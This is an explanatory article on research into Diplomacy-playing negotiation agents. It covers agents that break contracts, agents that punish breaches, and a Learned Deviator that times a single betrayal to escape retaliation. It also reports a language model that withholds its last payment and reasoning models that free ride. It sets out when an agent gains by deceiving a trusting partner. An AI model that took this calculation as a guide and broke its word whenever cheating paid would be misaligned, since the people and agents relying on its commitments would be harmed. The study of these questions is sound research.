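Propose-Choose gave the negotiators a larger advantage even though they could make only one deal per turn, probably because they could use its contracts to arrange active help, such as Italian support for an attack on Munich, while Peace only prevents harm. But the two tests differ in both the protocol and the type of contract, so it's unclear which matters more. Kramár and colleagues note that a different contract might have done better under Mutual Proposal. The team also helped the negotiators under Propose-Choose by having them ignore the silent agents. Otherwise the negotiators might have wasted their one choice on a contract that could never take effect.

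The silent agents were fairly strong opponents. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) had tested agents of this kind against DipNet, a network that imitates human players. A single DipNet scored only 0.8 percent against six agents trained by the best of the paper's methods. The paper also found that an opponent designed to exploit an agent's weaknesses could win up to 48 percent of its games against six copies of that agent. The negotiators use the same networks, so they may share some of these weaknesses. They faced no people or unrelated programs in the negotiation tests, so it's hard to know how useful their contracts would be against other opponents.

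### What the agents cannot negotiate

A contract involves only two players and covers only the next turn. So three powers can't sign a joint agreement to attack a fourth, and Italy can't offer to support Austria now in return for Austria's support next year.

The agents also have no way to value a lasting alliance, because their value function comes from the silent agents. When Italy estimates what a deal with Austria is worth, it in effect assumes that the rest of the game will go as it would among silent players, so it doesn't count Austria's future help as an ally. The two may still make peace turn after turn, but only because each new calculation happens to favour it.

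The agents had finished learning before they began to negotiate. The team wrote the bargaining methods by hand, as well as the punishments it added later. The experiments can therefore measure how well these rules work, but not whether agents would learn to follow them. Kramár and colleagues suggest that agents might become stronger if they learned to negotiate while learning to choose moves.

Other researchers have trained agents to make contracts. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Edward Hughes and colleagues trained agents for games with many competing players. The agents learned to sign contracts, including longer-lasting ones that relied on punishment. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues trained agents to learn what to propose, whether to commit to the joint plan, and how to act without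 an agreement. Each agent tried to maximise its own long-term return rather than follow a fixed rule such as the Nash product. If every agent committed, the environment made them all carry out the plan.

Language models can negotiate the terms in ordinary conversation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this in a two-player board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Before the first move, the players agreed which squares they would pay for on each other's behalf, so a contract could cover the whole game. In one version, the program turned the agreement into code and transferred the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model reread the conversation each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. Wyse and colleagues found that the contracts could produce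 better joint results than ordinary trading. But the players did not have to rely on each other's word, because under both kinds of contract the program made the promised payments itself whenever the player who owed them had enough chips.

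## What does an agent gain by breaking agreements with partners who keep them?

In ordinary Diplomacy, nothing forces players to keep their promises. To study agents that can sign a contract and then ignore it, Kramár and colleagues built the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator. Both use the same networks as the Baseline Negotiators and propose and accept contracts in the same way, so a partner can't tell them from honest agents until the players reveal their orders.

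### How the deviators choose their orders

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if neither it nor its partner had agreed to a contract, which Bachrach and Kramár describe as forgetting the contract. It runs Sampled Best Response with its ordinary policy, so it considers actions that the contract forbids. It also samples its partner's actions from the partner's ordinary policy, without accounting for the partner's promise.

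The Simple Deviator doesn't set out to cheat. It breaks a Peace contract only if its preferred action happens to attack the partner. A Propose-Choose contract fixes every order, so the agent keeps it only if its preferred action happens to match the contract for every unit, which must be rare for a country with several units.

The Conditional Deviator remembers the contract and relies on its partner to keep it. When it has a deal, it chooses its orders as follows:

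1. It draws combinations of the other players' actions as Sampled Best Response always does, except that a partner's actions come from the policy that obeys the contract.
2. It draws candidate actions for itself from its ordinary policy, without regard to its own promises, and finds the one that gives it the best average chance of winning.
3. It draws a second set of candidates from a policy that obeys all its contracts, and finds the best of those against the same combinations.
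4. It takes the action from step 2 if that action's estimate is higher, and otherwise the one from step 3.

If the action from step 2 respects the contract, the agent keeps its word. Otherwise, it breaks the contract for any estimated improvement in its chance of winning, whether 0.001 or 0.1, because the calculation leaves out any harm the agent would suffer if caught.

### One choice, two deviators

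Suppose Italy and Austria have signed a Propose-Choose contract under which Austria's army in Bohemia will attack Munich with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia. Without Italy's promise, Austria's ordinary policy would attack Munich in only one draw out of five and otherwise send the army back to Vienna. The table gives invented chances of winning for three orders Italy might consider.

| Italy's order to the army in Tyrolia | If Austria attacks Munich | If Austria returns to Vienna | Simple Deviator's estimate | Conditional Deviator's estimate |
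|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the attack, as agreed | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.144 | 0.16 |
| Move to Vienna | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.140 | 0.22 |
| Move to Piedmont | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The Conditional Deviator assumes that Austria will attack Munich and leave Vienna empty. It values taking Vienna at 0.22 and keeping the agreement at 0.16, so it moves to Vienna.

The Simple Deviator gives Austria's attack a weight of only one fifth, so it rates Piedmont above Vienna. Austria then attacks Munich as agreed and fails without support. Italy ends up with a chance of 0.15, when it could have had 0.16 by keeping its promise.

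The Simple Deviator would do better if Austria's ordinary policy attacked Munich in half the draws. The estimate for Vienna would then rise to 0.17, and the Simple Deviator would move there too. The Conditional Deviator would sometimes keep the agreement. If the contract also required a second Austrian army to stay in Vienna, for example, Italy's move there would fail, and supporting the attack might well be the best order.

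### How often the deviators won

Kramár and colleagues ran games with *k* deviators and 7 − *k* honest Baseline Negotiators, for every *k* from 1 to 6 and under both protocols, and measured the winrate ratio over 10,000 games per setting. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the honest agents. Conditional Deviators won about two to three times as often as the honest agents.

The winrate that such a ratio implies for each player depends on how many deviators there are. The rows below show winrates calculated from round-number ratios, not measured ones, again using the fact that the seven winrates add up to 100 percent.

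| Deviators in the game | Winrate ratio | Each deviator wins | Each Baseline Negotiator wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 15.8% | 5.3% |

A lone deviator with a ratio of 3 would win a third of its games. If it had kept its agreements, it would have been one of seven equal players and won 14.3 percent, so cheating would multiply its winrate by 2.3. The ratio is higher than 2.3 because the other six players also win less often. With six deviators, each one gains very little, and the ratio mostly reflects how badly the one honest player does.

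Because the total number of wins is fixed, if deviators do better than honest agents in every mix, they always win more than the average of 14.3 percent and honest agents always win less. An honest agent therefore gains by switching, however many others have already switched. The same holds in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that mutual cheating there leaves both players worse off than if both had cooperated. In Diplomacy, seven deviators would share the same total number of wins as seven honest agents.

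When a game has two or more Deviators, they also face each other, and the Conditional Deviator is then wrong to forecast that its partner will comply. Two of them might make peace, and each might leave a home center empty to seize one of the other's. Anthony and colleagues point out that a best response to one policy can be arbitrarily poor against a different one. The Conditional Deviator chooses its orders in response to a partner who complies, so they may work badly against a partner who doesn't.

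### Freedom and foreknowledge

A deviator that cheats an honest partner has two possible advantages. It can ignore the restriction it agreed to, so it can take Vienna. It may also know what its partner is about to do, so it can tell that Vienna will be empty. The three agents combine these advantages differently.

| Agent | Can break its own promise | Uses the partner's promise to predict its orders |
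|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | No | Yes |
| Simple Deviator | Yes | No |
| Conditional Deviator | Yes | Yes |

The cleanest comparison comes from Propose-Choose. An honest agent with a contract there has only one permitted action, so knowing its partner's orders can't change what it does. The Simple Deviator also makes no use of that knowledge, but it is free to break the contract, so its lead over the Baseline Negotiator measures the value of that freedom alone. The Conditional Deviator's further lead measures the added value of choosing its own orders with that knowledge.

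Under Mutual Proposal, the honest agent can use the knowledge that a partner has promised peace to move armies away from that partner. The Simple Deviator gives up this benefit and still wins more often than the Baseline Negotiator, so the freedom to break agreements must be worth more than the knowledge.

An agent that ignores its contracts still benefits from them because its partners keep theirs. Under a Peace contract, Austria stays out of Italy's centers and plans its moves as if Italy could not enter Austria's. The Simple Deviator then plays an ordinary game of Diplomacy against neighbours who have stopped attacking it and don't prepare for its attacks.

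Kramár and colleagues call the Conditional Deviator's lead overwhelming, so knowledge evidently adds a good deal. But knowledge and freedom don't each contribute a fixed share of the gain. Most of it comes from having both, at least in positions like the one in the example above. There, freedom without knowledge took Italy from 0.16 to 0.15, knowledge without freedom would have left it at 0.16, and the two together raised it to 0.22.

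Accurate forecasts can help an agent a lot even where there are no promises to break. The exploiting agent that won nearly half its games against silent opponents did so by running Sampled Best Response with the opponents' own policy as its forecast. That policy gave it only probabilities for the six opponents' orders, but under a Propose-Choose contract the Conditional Deviator knows every order that one partner will give, because the partner has volunteered the information.

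### Partners who never learn

These results depend on the fact that the Baseline Negotiators don't react to being cheated. Their designers built them for contracts that nobody can break. After Italy takes Vienna, Austria runs its usual calculation on the new board, and if peace with Italy looks profitable, it proposes peace again. It then plans its next orders on the assumption that Italy will comply, so Italy can cheat it every turn.

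The experiment therefore measures only the value of exploiting unconditional trust. To study dishonesty among players who can remember broken agreements, the team also built agents that stop dealing with a cheat or retaliate against it.

The gain can be very large. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) simulated a catering contract that nothing enforces. A customer makes six payments, and a supplier delivers meals in the five weeks between them. Some players were simple programs that either always keep the contract, keep it until the other side breaks it, or never perform. The table shows the supplier's average profit over 180 contracts.

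| | Customer always pays | Customer stops paying after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps the contract | $49.80 | $49.00 |
| Supplier delivers nothing | $145.40 | $56.30 |

A supplier who delivers nothing earns an extra $95.60 from a customer who always pays, but only an extra $7.30 from one who stops paying after a breach. Cheating the second customer is still slightly profitable because the first payment arrives before the first delivery is due, so the supplier can keep the money and disappear.

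Cheating a trusting partner doesn't always benefit the cheater, either. In the same simulation, a customer who never paid ended up with meals and unspent budget worth $265, compared with about $343 for one who paid in full, even though the supplier never stopped trying to deliver. The supplier started with only $20 or $40 and needed the customer's money to buy ingredients. By not paying, the customer lost meals that were worth more to it than the money it kept.

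A Diplomacy player has much less reason than a trading agent to worry about ruining a partner. If Italy ruins Austria, it loses a possible helper but also gets rid of a rival, and in a game with one winner, weakening a rival is an advantage in itself. This partly explains the deviators' success, so it would be risky to expect the same success from trading agents that break agreements.

An agent could gain more than the deviators do by choosing better when to cheat. The deviators break a contract whenever doing so makes the next position look slightly better, without considering whether a later breach would bring more. As a catering customer, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid until all the meals had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It averaged $366.10 against suppliers that would have stopped delivering after a breach, compared with $343.80 for a customer program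 that kept the contract.

Even when they can see the evidence, language models sometimes act much like a program that goes on trusting a partner who cheats it every turn. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played ten rounds of simple economic games, announcing their actions before choosing them. After each round, the models saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated their trust in each of the others. In groups that mixed models from different companies, some treated the announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and persisted through the tenth.

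## Does punishing deviators make agreements hold?

Cheaters did well in those games partly because the Baseline Negotiators kept trusting players who had cheated them. Kramár and colleagues therefore built two types of agent that react to a breach. Both behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them. For the rest of the game, a Binary Negotiator then makes no agreements with that player. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to lower that player's chance of winning. Neither agent breaks its own contracts, even to punish.

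### Refusing to deal again

Suppose Austria is a Binary Negotiator, and Italy breaks a contract with it and takes Vienna. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, Austria stops offering Italy peace. Under Propose-Choose, it never again chooses a contract that involves Italy. It deals with the other players as before.

Shunning hurts Italy a good deal, although Bachrach and Kramár call it "a mild reaction". Without a contract, Austria is free to attack Italy's centers and no longer plans its moves as if Italy would stay out of Austria's. Italy also loses its advance knowledge of Austria's orders, which had helped the Conditional Deviator so much. It can cheat each Binary Negotiator only once, although there may be six of them at the start of the game.

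Refusing further deals with an offender also hurts the victim if the offender would have kept some of them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a paper on how cooperation evolves, calls the lost benefits of cooperation a large sacrifice for avoiding exploitation. The loss is greatest when a whole group shares the benefits. *When Punishment Pays* explains that reciprocity works well in pairs, but a member of a larger group who stops contributing in retaliation harms everyone in it. Diplomacy contracts involve only two players, so Austria can refuse Italy and still make peace with Russia.

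### Paying to weaken the offender

A Sanctioning Agent still chooses its orders by Sampled Best Response, but it ranks them differently after a breach. If player *i* is the punisher and player *j* the offender, the agent picks the action with the highest average value of

*V*<sub>*i*</sub> − α*V*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *V*<sub>*i*</sub> and *V*<sub>*j*</sub> are the two players' chances of winning from the resulting position. The number α, which is zero or more, sets the weight on harming the offender. At α = 0 the agent ignores the breach, and as α grows without limit it stops caring about its own chances. The DeepMind team used α = 1.

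Suppose Austria can either attack Munich and leave Italy alone (action A) or turn its armies on Italy (action B). The chances are invented.

| Austria's action | Austria's chance | Italy's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack Munich | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| B: attack Italy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

At α = 0 Austria attacks Munich, and at α = 1 it attacks Italy. The choice flips where the two scores are equal:

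0.20 − 0.25α = 0.17 − 0.12α, so α = 0.03 / 0.13 ≈ 0.23

Punishing Italy lowers Austria's chance of winning by 0.03 and Italy's by 0.13. One can read α as the largest loss the agent will accept for each unit of loss it inflicts. Here the ratio is 0.23, far below the limit of 1 that the team set. With α = 1, Austria would still attack Italy if doing so cut its own chance from 0.20 to 0.08, because that loss is smaller than Italy's.

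If several players have cheated the agent, it subtracts α times each one's chance of winning from its own. If all six others have cheated it, the subtraction doesn't change its choice. The seven chances add up to 1, so at α = 1 the score is *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − (1 − *V*<sub>*i*</sub>), or 2*V*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1, which is highest when the agent's own chance of winning is highest.

The new score also affects which deals the agent accepts from other players. Suppose peace with Germany would lower Austria's chance from 0.125 to 0.120 and Italy's from 0.20 to 0.18. A Baseline Negotiator playing Austria would not propose this peace, but a Sanctioning Agent would, because its score would rise from −0.075 to −0.060. Under Propose-Choose, the grudge affects which contract the agent chooses but not which contracts it proposes.

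### How the punishers did against deviators

Kramár and colleagues repeated their earlier test, with one to six Conditional Deviators in each game and one kind of defensive agent in the remaining seats. The overall pattern was the same under both protocols.

Deviators had a much smaller lead over Binary Negotiators than over Baseline Negotiators, and in some line-ups they fell behind. They could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when only a few players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better against deviators. In games with at most three deviators, where Sanctioning Agents were the majority, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

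Games with a single deviator are the best test of whether an agent gains by starting to cheat. If the lone deviator wins less often than the other six agents, its win rate is below the 14.3 percent it would have had by keeping its word.

The same arithmetic can favor deviating when most players already do. If six deviators each win more often than the one remaining Binary Negotiator, that player wins less than 14.3 percent of games. It could raise its win rate to 14.3 percent by deviating too, since all seven players would then be alike. So a large majority of punishers can make deviating unprofitable, but a few punishers among many deviators may have good reason to stop punishing.

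The number of deviators in a game matters partly because Conditional Deviators never punish anyone. A lone deviator can make enemies of all six other players. When six of the seven players are deviators, each can make only one enemy, because the other five deviators will keep signing contracts with it however often it breaks them. Defensive agents also continue to benefit from dealing with each other, and they benefit more when there are more honest partners.

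### Bystanders do nothing

A defensive agent reacts only to breaches of its own contracts. If Italy breaks an agreement with Austria by taking Vienna, Germany will still treat Italy as a reliable partner in any agreement the two have on the next turn. The agents cannot warn each other and have no shared list of offenders.

This probably matters little against the Conditional Deviator, which cheats so readily that it betrays most of its partners early. Under Mutual Proposal, a player at peace with several neighbours can betray them all on one turn and face several punishers on the next. Under Propose-Choose, a player has at most one partner per turn, so it can add at most one punisher per turn. A deviator that carefully chose a single victim would face only one punisher under either protocol.

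*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared punishment by victims with punishment by third parties in populations of learning agents. Both encouraged cooperation, but third-party punishment eventually led to more of it, and the two together led to the most. In Diplomacy, however, negotiations are private, so if Austria accused Italy of breaking a deal and Germany punished Italy on Austria's word alone, Germany could be attacking an innocent player.

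### Weakening a cheat and deterring one

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* separates two functions of punishment. Punishment can make free riders worse off relative to those who punish them, and it can lead free riders to start cooperating. The games against Conditional Deviators test only the first function, because a Conditional Deviator takes no account of retaliation and cheats as readily in its last game as in its first. It loses to a majority of Sanctioning Agents because they weaken it. To test deterrence, the team needed a deviator that could adjust to punishment.

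Language-model agents don't always change their behavior when punished. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Across all the sanctioned agents, the median time between a sanction and the agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and its reasoning treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a setback. Unlike Anchor, a Diplomacy agent that learns from wins and losses at least has a reason to avoid punishment, because punishment lowers the score it is trying to raise.

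Punishment also has to fall on the right player. Researchers often study this with public goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a pot that benefits everyone. When human players can pay to punish others, contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among language models of any size. Models that contributed more received more punishment, and the amount a model received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave out in the next. DeepMind's agents avoid this problem because a contract lists the permitted actions exactly, so the program only has to check whether the partner's orders were among them.

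### Would a player who only wants to win carry out the threat?

In the example, attacking Italy is a poor move for Austria, because Italy has already taken Vienna and attacking Munich would give Austria a better chance of winning. If Italy expected Austria to see this, Italy would have little reason to fear punishment.

Game theorists judge such threats by whether the players' strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including those after a breach. The earlier table for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is based on grim trigger, a strategy in which one breach ends cooperation for good. Grim trigger passes this test if another round is likely enough. Austria's attack on Italy fails because Austria could do better by changing its own orders.

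Austria also does not gain a useful reputation for toughness, because none of the other agents in these experiments becomes more careful after seeing it attack Italy.

The benefits of punishment go largely to other players. In the example, the five bystanders have a combined 0.55 chance of winning under action A and 0.71 under action B, an average gain of 0.032 each. Italy's chance falls by 0.13, and Austria, which did the fighting, loses 0.03. Players would therefore like someone else to do the punishing, which biologists and economists call the second-order free-rider problem. *When Punishment Pays* describes the usual theoretical worry that players who cooperate but don't punish will gradually replace those who do both, leaving nothing to protect cooperation.

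Some language models free ride even when players can punish each other. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites public goods experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which players could pay to sanction each other. Conventional models kept contributions at 69 to 94 percent. Models trained to reason before answering, from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, kept them at 27 to 63 percent, and their explicit reasoning led them to free ride.

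DeepMind's agents carry out the threat because their programmers made them switch to a different goal after a breach. An agent that maximises *V*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>*j*</sub> has no reason to choose action A. This is an advantage of programs over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that players whose intentions are visible may do better by binding themselves to irrevocable rules than by deciding afresh each time. But the rule deters only players who know about it. A Sanctioning Agent behaves just like a Baseline Negotiator until someone cheats it, so an opponent that can't read its code has to discover the threat by being punished, perhaps over many games.

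### What happens if the punishers can change

In a supplementary analysis, Kramár and colleagues asked how a population of Sanctioning Agents might change if its members could learn. They considered Sanctioning Agents that break contracts themselves, and the incentive to stop punishing when it hurts the punisher. They concluded that the population is only near an equilibrium, because an agent can gain a little by changing its behaviour alone. Even the best deviator they tuned against Sanctioning Agents had only a slight advantage over them.

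If Sanctioning Agents keep learning, some might begin to break an occasional contract because doing so wins slightly more games. Their victims would then have to punish them, and would win fewer games as a result. Bachrach and Kramár note that punishers lose more wins as more agents deviate. If the loss becomes large enough, agents may learn to stop punishing, which would make breaking contracts more advantageous. They warn that cooperation could erode gradually in this way.

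Punishment could also disappear without anyone cheating first. In a population where every player keeps every contract, Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators give identical orders and win equally often. Players therefore lose nothing by giving up punishment, and nothing stops Baseline Negotiators from becoming more common. A deviator that eventually appeared would have many players to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar danger in evolutionary versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where successful retaliators make the population safe for unconditional cooperators, who may then attract exploiters.

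It's hard to say how quickly either process would happen, because the team did not train a population of negotiators over many generations. A near-equilibrium might last a long time if agents change slowly or if the designers leave the punishment rule in place.

### Punishment without forgiveness

Like grim trigger, a Defensive Agent never forgives. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, does. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments, which he attributed partly to its willingness to cooperate again with a past offender.

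We can measure the value of forgiveness with the earlier payoffs. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 6 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 8 and its victim gets 5. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9 and one player cheats in the first round. A tit-for-tat partner cheats once in return, and if the offender accepts this and goes back to keeping its promises, both cooperate from the third round on.

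| What happens | Offender's expected total | Victim's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever cheats | 70 | 70 |
| One breach, answered by tit-for-tat | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| One breach, answered by grim trigger | 62 | 59 |

Both strategies make this breach unprofitable, but the victim loses 11 points under grim trigger and only 1.1 under tit-for-tat, which forgives and so preserves almost all the value of the relationship.

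Grim trigger's permanent punishment has an advantage in Diplomacy, though, because it can deter a player from taking an unusually good opportunity to cheat when a single act of retaliation cannot. In the table, cheating against tit-for-tat leaves the offender only 0.8 points worse off. If one round offered an extra 2 points for cheating, as an empty Vienna might, the offender would come out ahead against tit-for-tat, but grim trigger would still deter the cheating.

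Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. If both players follow it strictly and one cheats, they take turns cheating each other from then on. With these payoffs, a victim that retaliates can expect 65.8 points from that round onward, compared with 70 if it overlooks the breach. For this reason, tit-for-tat is generally not subgame perfect. Grim trigger never forgives, but its threat is believable. A Sanctioning Agent never forgives either, and its threat is believable only because the agent can't choose not to carry it out.

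In a seven-player game, an agent that refuses to forgive can badly damage its own chances. Suppose Russia is one turn from winning and Austria can stop it only by helping Italy. Using invented values again, suppose helping gives Austria a 0.10 chance of winning and Italy 0.30, while refusing gives Austria 0.02 and Italy 0.03. At α = 1, helping scores −0.20 and refusing scores −0.01, so a Sanctioning Agent playing Austria refuses. It gives up most of its own chance and probably lets Russia win, over a contract that Italy may have broken many game years earlier. Human players often have to work with someone who once betrayed them, and an agent that can't do this is at a disadvantage.

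Italy can't repair its relations with Austria by behaving well, so it has no reason to hold back from further attacks. The punishment also ignores the size of the offence. By contrast, in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose punishment depends on how serious the defection is and on a probability that changes over time. They report that this discouraged defection while avoiding much wasteful punishment.

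Mistakes are a further problem for any rule that never forgives, such as grim trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that grim trigger generally came to make up more than half of the population in Linster's evolutionary simulations, where strategies were mostly carried out without error. But it did badly in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where every strategy had some chance of making the wrong move, because one accidental defection between two grim players leads both to defect for the rest of the game.

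In DeepMind's setting, contracts are exact, all orders are public, and the agents never enter an order by mistake. People make mistakes and disagree about what they promised. If two players make an agreement every turn for 50 turns and each keeps it 99 percent of the time, the chance that both keep every agreement is only about 37 percent. Under a rule of permanent punishment, most such alliances would end in a feud that neither player wanted.

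One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which randomly forgives some breaches. How often it should forgive depends on the payoffs, because an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. In the game above, the standard formula gives a forgiveness rate of one half.

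## When does an agent that expects punishment still break its word?

Retaliation takes time, so a player who breaks a promise on the last turn of the game never faces any. If Austria and Italy know that the game ends after Fall 1907, Italy can take Vienna that Fall without risking retaliation, and Austria shouldn't rely on Italy's promise not to.

### Why a known last turn undermines earlier promises

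This problem also affects earlier turns. In Spring 1907, Italy would keep its word only to earn Austria's cooperation in the Fall, but neither player expects any cooperation then, so Italy has no reason to keep it. The same argument applies to Fall 1906, and so on back to the first turn. Game theorists call this backward induction. In the repeated dilemma with the earlier payoffs, two players who know they will meet exactly ten times would break every promise and finish with 60 points each, although they could have had 70.

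The argument is weaker in Diplomacy than in the dilemma. Even on the last turn, neither player gains by breaking some deals, such as an agreement to send two armies to different empty centers. A player with nothing left to win can also retaliate without losing anything. If no order would gain Austria anything in Fall 1907, it can decide whether to support a French attack on Venice based on how Italy behaved in the Spring. This gives Italy a reason to keep its Spring promises, but not its Fall ones.

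Doubt about a player's character can also give that player a reason to keep its word. If Austria thinks Italy may be someone who always keeps promises, Italy benefits from looking like that kind of player until near the end, when it can exploit Austria's trust.

### Why an uncertain end helps

Without a time limit, a game ends when somebody owns 18 centers or the survivors agree to a draw, so nobody knows in advance when it will end. Anthony and colleagues added a random cutoff to their silent agents' training games. Each game ran for at least two years, then had a 5 percent chance every year of being declared a draw. Unless somebody won first, the players could expect about 20 more years, whether the game was in its fifth year or its thirtieth.

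Backward induction doesn't work in such a game because there is no end date to reason back from. Even if there were one, the networks, which the negotiators also use, couldn't have counted down to it, because their inputs include the season but not the year.

Wins are less random because they depend on the position. A player with 9 centers is years away from winning, while a player with 16 may win next Fall. Suppose Italy and Austria both know they will trust each other only until one of them gets close to 18 centers, and each trusting round has a 0.9 probability of leading to another. With the earlier payoffs, a breach gains one point now and loses one point in every later trusting round. There are nine of those on average, so both players keep their word even though they know the alliance won't last.

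This works only because the players can't tell which round of trust will be the last. If everyone could see that Italy was certain to reach 16 centers next Fall, they would stop trusting each other a turn earlier. The further ahead they can predict the board, the earlier trust fails.

A Diplomacy player can also end the game by breaking a promise. If Italy has 17 centers and takes the eighteenth from Austria, it wins immediately, so Austria has no chance to punish it.

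### Weighing the gain against the retaliation

A simple rule covers all these cases. A player who cares only about its own result should break a promise when

immediate gain > chance of effective retaliation × cost of that retaliation

Suppose that breaking a promise would raise Italy's chance of winning by 0.05, and that effective retaliation would lower it by 0.20. Italy should break the promise if the chance of effective retaliation is below 0.05 / 0.20, or one quarter.

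| Chance of effective retaliation | Expected cost | Net effect on Italy's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.13 |

Austria can punish Italy for breaking a promise only if the game continues, Austria still has units in the right places, and it chooses to use them against Italy. Suppose that in the middle of the game these conditions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, each given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is about 0.49, which is high enough that Italy should keep its promise. Late in the game, the first two probabilities might fall to 0.6 and 0.3. The chance then drops to about 0.16, and Italy should break its promise, although Austria is just as willing to punish it as before.

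The rule leaves out the value of waiting. If Austria never forgives, Italy can cheat it only once, so a breach now gives up the chance of a better one later. Suppose a breach today has a net value of 0.03, but Italy has a two-thirds chance of a later opportunity worth 0.06. Waiting is worth 0.04, so Italy should keep its word for now. An agent that plans its one breach well will therefore keep its word on many turns when a breach would have been a net gain.

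### The Learned Deviator

Kramár and colleagues built an agent, the Learned Deviator, to look for the moment to break its word even though it expects punishment. It plays against Sanctioning Agents, which punish a breach for the rest of the game. The Learned Deviator uses two numbers each turn, φ and ψ.

The first number, φ, is the immediate gain from a breach:

φ = (value of the agent's best action) − (value of its best action that keeps its contracts)

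The agent calculates both values assuming that its partners will keep their side of the deal. In the earlier example, Italy valued taking Vienna at 0.22 and supporting Austria at 0.16, so φ was 0.06.

The gain φ is "immediate" only in that it ignores punishment for the broken contract. The value function still estimates how the game will end, assuming that silent agents play it out, and silent agents also feud. Anthony and colleagues found that two neighbours in conflict on one turn were more likely to be in conflict on the next. So φ probably includes some of the ordinary fighting that follows an attack, but not the additional harm from a Sanctioning Agent's punishment.

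The second number, ψ, estimates how much the agent has to fear from that grudge:

ψ = min(*V*<sub>partner</sub>, 1 − *V*<sub>self</sub> − *V*<sub>partner</sub>)

*V*<sub>self</sub> is the agent's own chance of winning after the breach, and *V*<sub>partner</sub> is the chance of its strongest contract partner at that point. The seven players' chances add up to 1, so the expression after the comma is the combined chance of the other five. The values below are invented.

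| Strongest partner | Agent's chance | Partner's chance | Other five players' chance | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One of several serious rivals | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The only serious rival | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ψ is low when the partner is weak, because a weak partner can't do much damage. It is also low when the partner is the agent's only serious rival. Kramár and colleagues reason that such a partner already wants to hold the agent back, so a broken contract gives it little extra motive. Retaliation hurts the agent most when the partner is strong but would otherwise have spent much of its effort on other players.

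ψ can never exceed half of 1 minus the agent's own chance of winning. An agent with a 0.90 chance of winning therefore has a ψ of 0.05 or less, whoever its partners are. So a low ψ can mean that the agent has almost won or that its victims are weak.

ψ is a fairly crude measure of danger because it counts only the strongest partner. Betraying three moderately strong partners at once can therefore look as safe as betraying one of them.

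### Choosing the thresholds

The agent has one threshold for φ and another for ψ. It behaves like an honest Baseline Negotiator until the first turn on which φ is above its threshold and ψ is below its threshold. It then plays as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

The Learned Deviator learned through a grid search, in which the team tried many pairs of thresholds and looked for the pair that won most often. For each pair, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. It didn't learn as it played, and its networks stayed fixed. To save computation, the agents drew half as many samples when estimating values as in the earlier experiments.

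Under the rule about gains and retaliation, a larger gain justifies a larger risk, which two separate thresholds can't fully express. If the thresholds were 0.05 for φ and 0.10 for ψ, the agent would refuse a gain of 0.30 when ψ was 0.11 but accept a gain of 0.06 when ψ was 0.09. A deviator that weighed the two numbers against each other might do better.

### What the best deviator achieved

The table gives the results for the strongest thresholds under each protocol.

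| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in winrate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Contracts kept, across all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

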